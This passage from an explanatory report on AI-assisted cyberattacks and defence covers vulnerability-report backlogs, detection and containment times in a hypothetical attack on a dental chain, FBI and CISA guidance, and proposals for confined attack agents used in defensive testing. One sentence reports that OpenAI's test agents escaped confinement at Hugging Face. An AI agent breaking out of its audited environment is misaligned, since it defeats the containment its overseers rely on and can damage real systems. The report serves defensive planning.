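Some of those reports describe no vulnerability, so there is nothing to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 were of this kind. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for findings that prove to be real does not necessarily contradict this, because it covers only the sixth of candidates that outside firms reviewed.

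Maintainers have also spent time on reports they didn't need. Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Its November count of reports sent directly to maintainers was about 1,700 lower because, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), it had stopped counting reports that duplicated its own earlier findings and some that it had withdrawn.

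The backlog supports the objection that defenders already know about more flaws than they can repair. It also shows a shortage of people to check what the models find. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its ability to validate findings was the bottleneck. Project Glasswing measures the supply of flaws, though. Defenders can have too much of that information and still know too little about what an attacker's agent could do with the flaws, which a cyber range measures.

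Attackers also exploit few flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the share has stayed near 1.4%. If that share applied to the 4,458 unfixed flaws, attackers would eventually exploit about 62 of them, and maintainers who knew which ones could fix them in weeks.

Even if attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, the danger can grow as the total rises. Organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. If attackers exploit 1.4% of them, that is roughly 1,400 flaws, up from fewer than 700. The share may also rise if agents make it worthwhile to attack obscure software that human intruders ignored. VulnCheck has seen attackers exploit only two (0.45%) of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic, but many of those flaws are recent and attackers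 may not have used them yet.

### A weekend attack

Repairs reduce the number of ways in. Once an intruder is inside, two other measures matter. Time to detect runs from the start of an attack until the defender recognises it. Time to contain runs from that moment until the intruder can go no further. (Some organisations start both clocks at different points, so their published figures aren't always comparable.) A defender stops the attack in time if

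time to detect + time to contain < time the attacker needs

Storm-0940 sometimes gained privileged access in less than three hours. In an FBI video, cyber chief Brett Leatherman gave the same figure for attackers using ARTEX, though Otto notes that the bureau didn't say how often attackers were that fast.

Suppose a group starts its attack on the dental chain at 02:00 on a Saturday. It takes over the booking server at 02:40, reaches the file server at 03:50 and opens the records database at 05:00. At 02:50, a monitoring tool detects the booking server trying to log in to other machines, which it never normally does. The table compares three responses. All the times are invented, apart from the three hours.

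| Response | Time to detect | Time to contain | Attack stopped at | What the group reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read the alert by email at 09:00, then look for a manager who can approve a shutdown | 7 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes | 10:15 | The patient records |
| The alert wakes a technician who already has permission to disconnect servers | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 03:20 | The booking server |
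| Software isolates the server and tells staff afterwards | 50 minutes | 2 minutes | 02:52 | The booking server |

Waking a technician who has permission to act saves almost seven hours compared with the email. Automatic isolation saves another 28 minutes. In this example, the chain gets most of the benefit from a phone alert and permission that a manager could give in advance.

Those 28 minutes matter more against a faster attacker. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide for defenders, cites one security firm's finding that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. At that speed, the group would reach the file server at 03:09, a minute before the technician recognised the attack. Only automatic isolation would stop the group at the booking server. Against an attack as fast as the 12-minute one on the Dutch institute, even that would work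 only if the alert came within about ten minutes.

Fast isolation helps only if something triggers it, and the basic alerting product that AISI tried did not detect AISI's agents at all. Without the 02:50 alert, the dental chain might learn of the theft only when a ransom note arrived. The chain therefore needs to test its alarms as well as its response to them.

### What the FBI and CISA advise

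The FBI's Countershift campaign runs until 1 March 2027 and involves all 55 FBI field offices and experts from CISA and the NSA. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) lists the campaign's six aims, which are for organisations to defend at machine speed, protect the passwords and keys that software uses, check updates from trusted suppliers, secure their own AI systems, verify the identity of people who ask for access, and plan how to keep working during an attack.

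The guide turns the first aim into a small exercise. An organisation picks one essential service, such as a portal where customers pay bills, and tests two protections it already has. It checks whether each protection acts automatically or only sends an alert, writes down what the on-call responder may do without asking, and names a substitute in case the usual decision-maker can't be reached. After each test, staff repeat an everyday task, such as paying a bill, to check that the service still works.

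Disabling an account may block new logins but leave an existing session open, so an intruder who is already logged in can carry on. This mistake is easy to miss, so the FBI recommends logging in with a practice account, disabling it, and checking that the open session ends too. An organisation could run this test every month to learn something about its defences that it could not learn from testing an AI model.

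In its December notice, the FBI says that core containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, should run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. CISA puts more weight on people. It wants organisations to approve and test containment steps beforehand, rehearse separate plans for different kinds of incident, such as stolen identities or exposed passwords, and practise preserving evidence.

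### When the defence causes the outage

An automatic system will sometimes isolate a healthy server. Suppose the dental chain faces one real attack every two years and one false alarm a month. Its software would wrongly cut off the booking system 24 times for every attack it stopped. If each outage lasted six hours, the chain would lose 144 hours of online booking over those two years. That may be acceptable if it protects patients' records, especially since receptionists can take bookings by phone.

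A water company can't make the same trade so easily. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, describes somebody at a small utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. He suggests that the government pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators could share, and give them access to regional responders who understand industrial systems (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

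The FBI's guide recommends starting with narrow protections that staff can easily reverse, and leaving any action that could interrupt an essential service to the person responsible for that service. It says that a restricted mode is safer than a complete stop for some industrial systems. Following this advice limits how much of the response an organisation can automate, especially where an attack could do the most physical harm.

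Attackers could exploit automatic containment too. If a burst of suspicious logins is enough to isolate the booking system, a group that only wants to disrupt the chain doesn't need to break in. Testers should therefore check both whether a protection stops a real intrusion and how easily an outsider can trigger it.

### Using attack agents to test defences

Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should build their own attack agents. For years, defenders relied on skilled labour being so scarce that attackers couldn't afford to tailor an attack to every small organisation. An agent makes each attempt so cheap that attackers can profit even if most attempts fail. Ordinary scanners help defenders find flaws but are poor at predicting how an attacker would combine them. Defenders can use an attack agent to try those combinations before an attacker does.

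This would help with the repair backlog. In the dental chain, a scanner might rank the outdated booking system and the password in the maintenance file as separate, moderate problems among hundreds. An agent that used one to reach the other would show that fixing either would block that route to the database. The FBI's December notice similarly tells organisations to start with the weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems, instead of working down a list sorted by severity.

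The paper proposes three controls on such agents. Developers would release them in stages according to measured ability, confine the most capable to closely audited cyber ranges, and use what they learn there to train separate agents that can only defend. The paper also answers the objection that attackers may find agents too unreliable to adopt. It argued in February that imperfect tools usually spread once they lower costs, and the autumn campaigns have since supported that argument.

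Confining test agents is harder than it sounds, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face in July. A range also contains only what its builders knew to copy, so it might well lack a forgotten maintenance file. The FBI recommends automated testing in organisations' own networks, where an agent could find such things but could also cause damage. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how many intrusions this kind of testing would prevent.

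The paper's figures also went out of date quickly. In February, it listed a best score of 28.9% on CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce software flaws. By October, Anthropic was reporting that models found more than 85% of those flaws. The paper recommends updating such tests regularly.

### What AI-assisted defence has achieved

The CyberGym scores show that models have become much better at finding flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders. Results for repairs are more mixed. Cornelißen's own project, KIberschutz, used AI to find 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of the flaws Anthropic found.

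KIberschutz averaged eight reports per project and Anthropic about 7.5, so volume alone doesn't obviously explain the difference. Cornelißen credits careful checking, as his team verifies each flaw and sends the maintainer reproducible evidence. That may well be right, but KIberschutz could also have chosen more responsive projects or easier flaws, and its figures are self-reported.

AI may speed up the repairs too. Anthropic's scanner now sends maintainers a proposed fix with each report, according to Gooding (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. Google's CodeMender agent writes fixes and checks them. SANS, a security training organisation, reported that Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, cited CodeMender when he argued that defenders need the same automation as attackers. Neither Gooding nor SANS says how much time these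 tools save. The measured results concern finding and fixing flaws, so they don't show whether AI helps a defender notice or isolate an intruder within three hours.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can agree that organisations should install updates, limit permissions and rehearse their response. They disagree about whether enough defenders will act on a warning in time. Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine. The gap between closed and open models is four months, and testing uses up some of it, so there is little time to spare. But Anthropic's partners began scanning their software within days of Glasswing's launch. Many of their repairs would not appear in the public counts, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products quietly.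 Warnings may therefore help large software makers much more than the dental chain, although the chain also benefits if it installs their updates.

The sides also disagree about whether stronger models will change attacks or only make them more numerous. CISA's finding and the low share of flaws that are exploited support the view that attacks will only become more numerous, in which case familiar defences matter most and a new test result changes little. The evidence that attacks will change is thinner but recent, and consists mainly of the previously unknown flaws that attackers used against the Dutch institute and, according to Amazon, several Asian universities. The autumn attackers also used weaker models than the best available, so their methods are a poor guide to what attackers will do once models comparable to the best are free.

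A third disagreement is over how specialists should spend their time. Those who can build a realistic range could instead help victims of attacks, or check the thousands of Anthropic's candidates that nobody has reviewed. This is a strong reason not to spend months of expert time on every new model, but a much weaker objection to rerunning an existing test, which can take only days.
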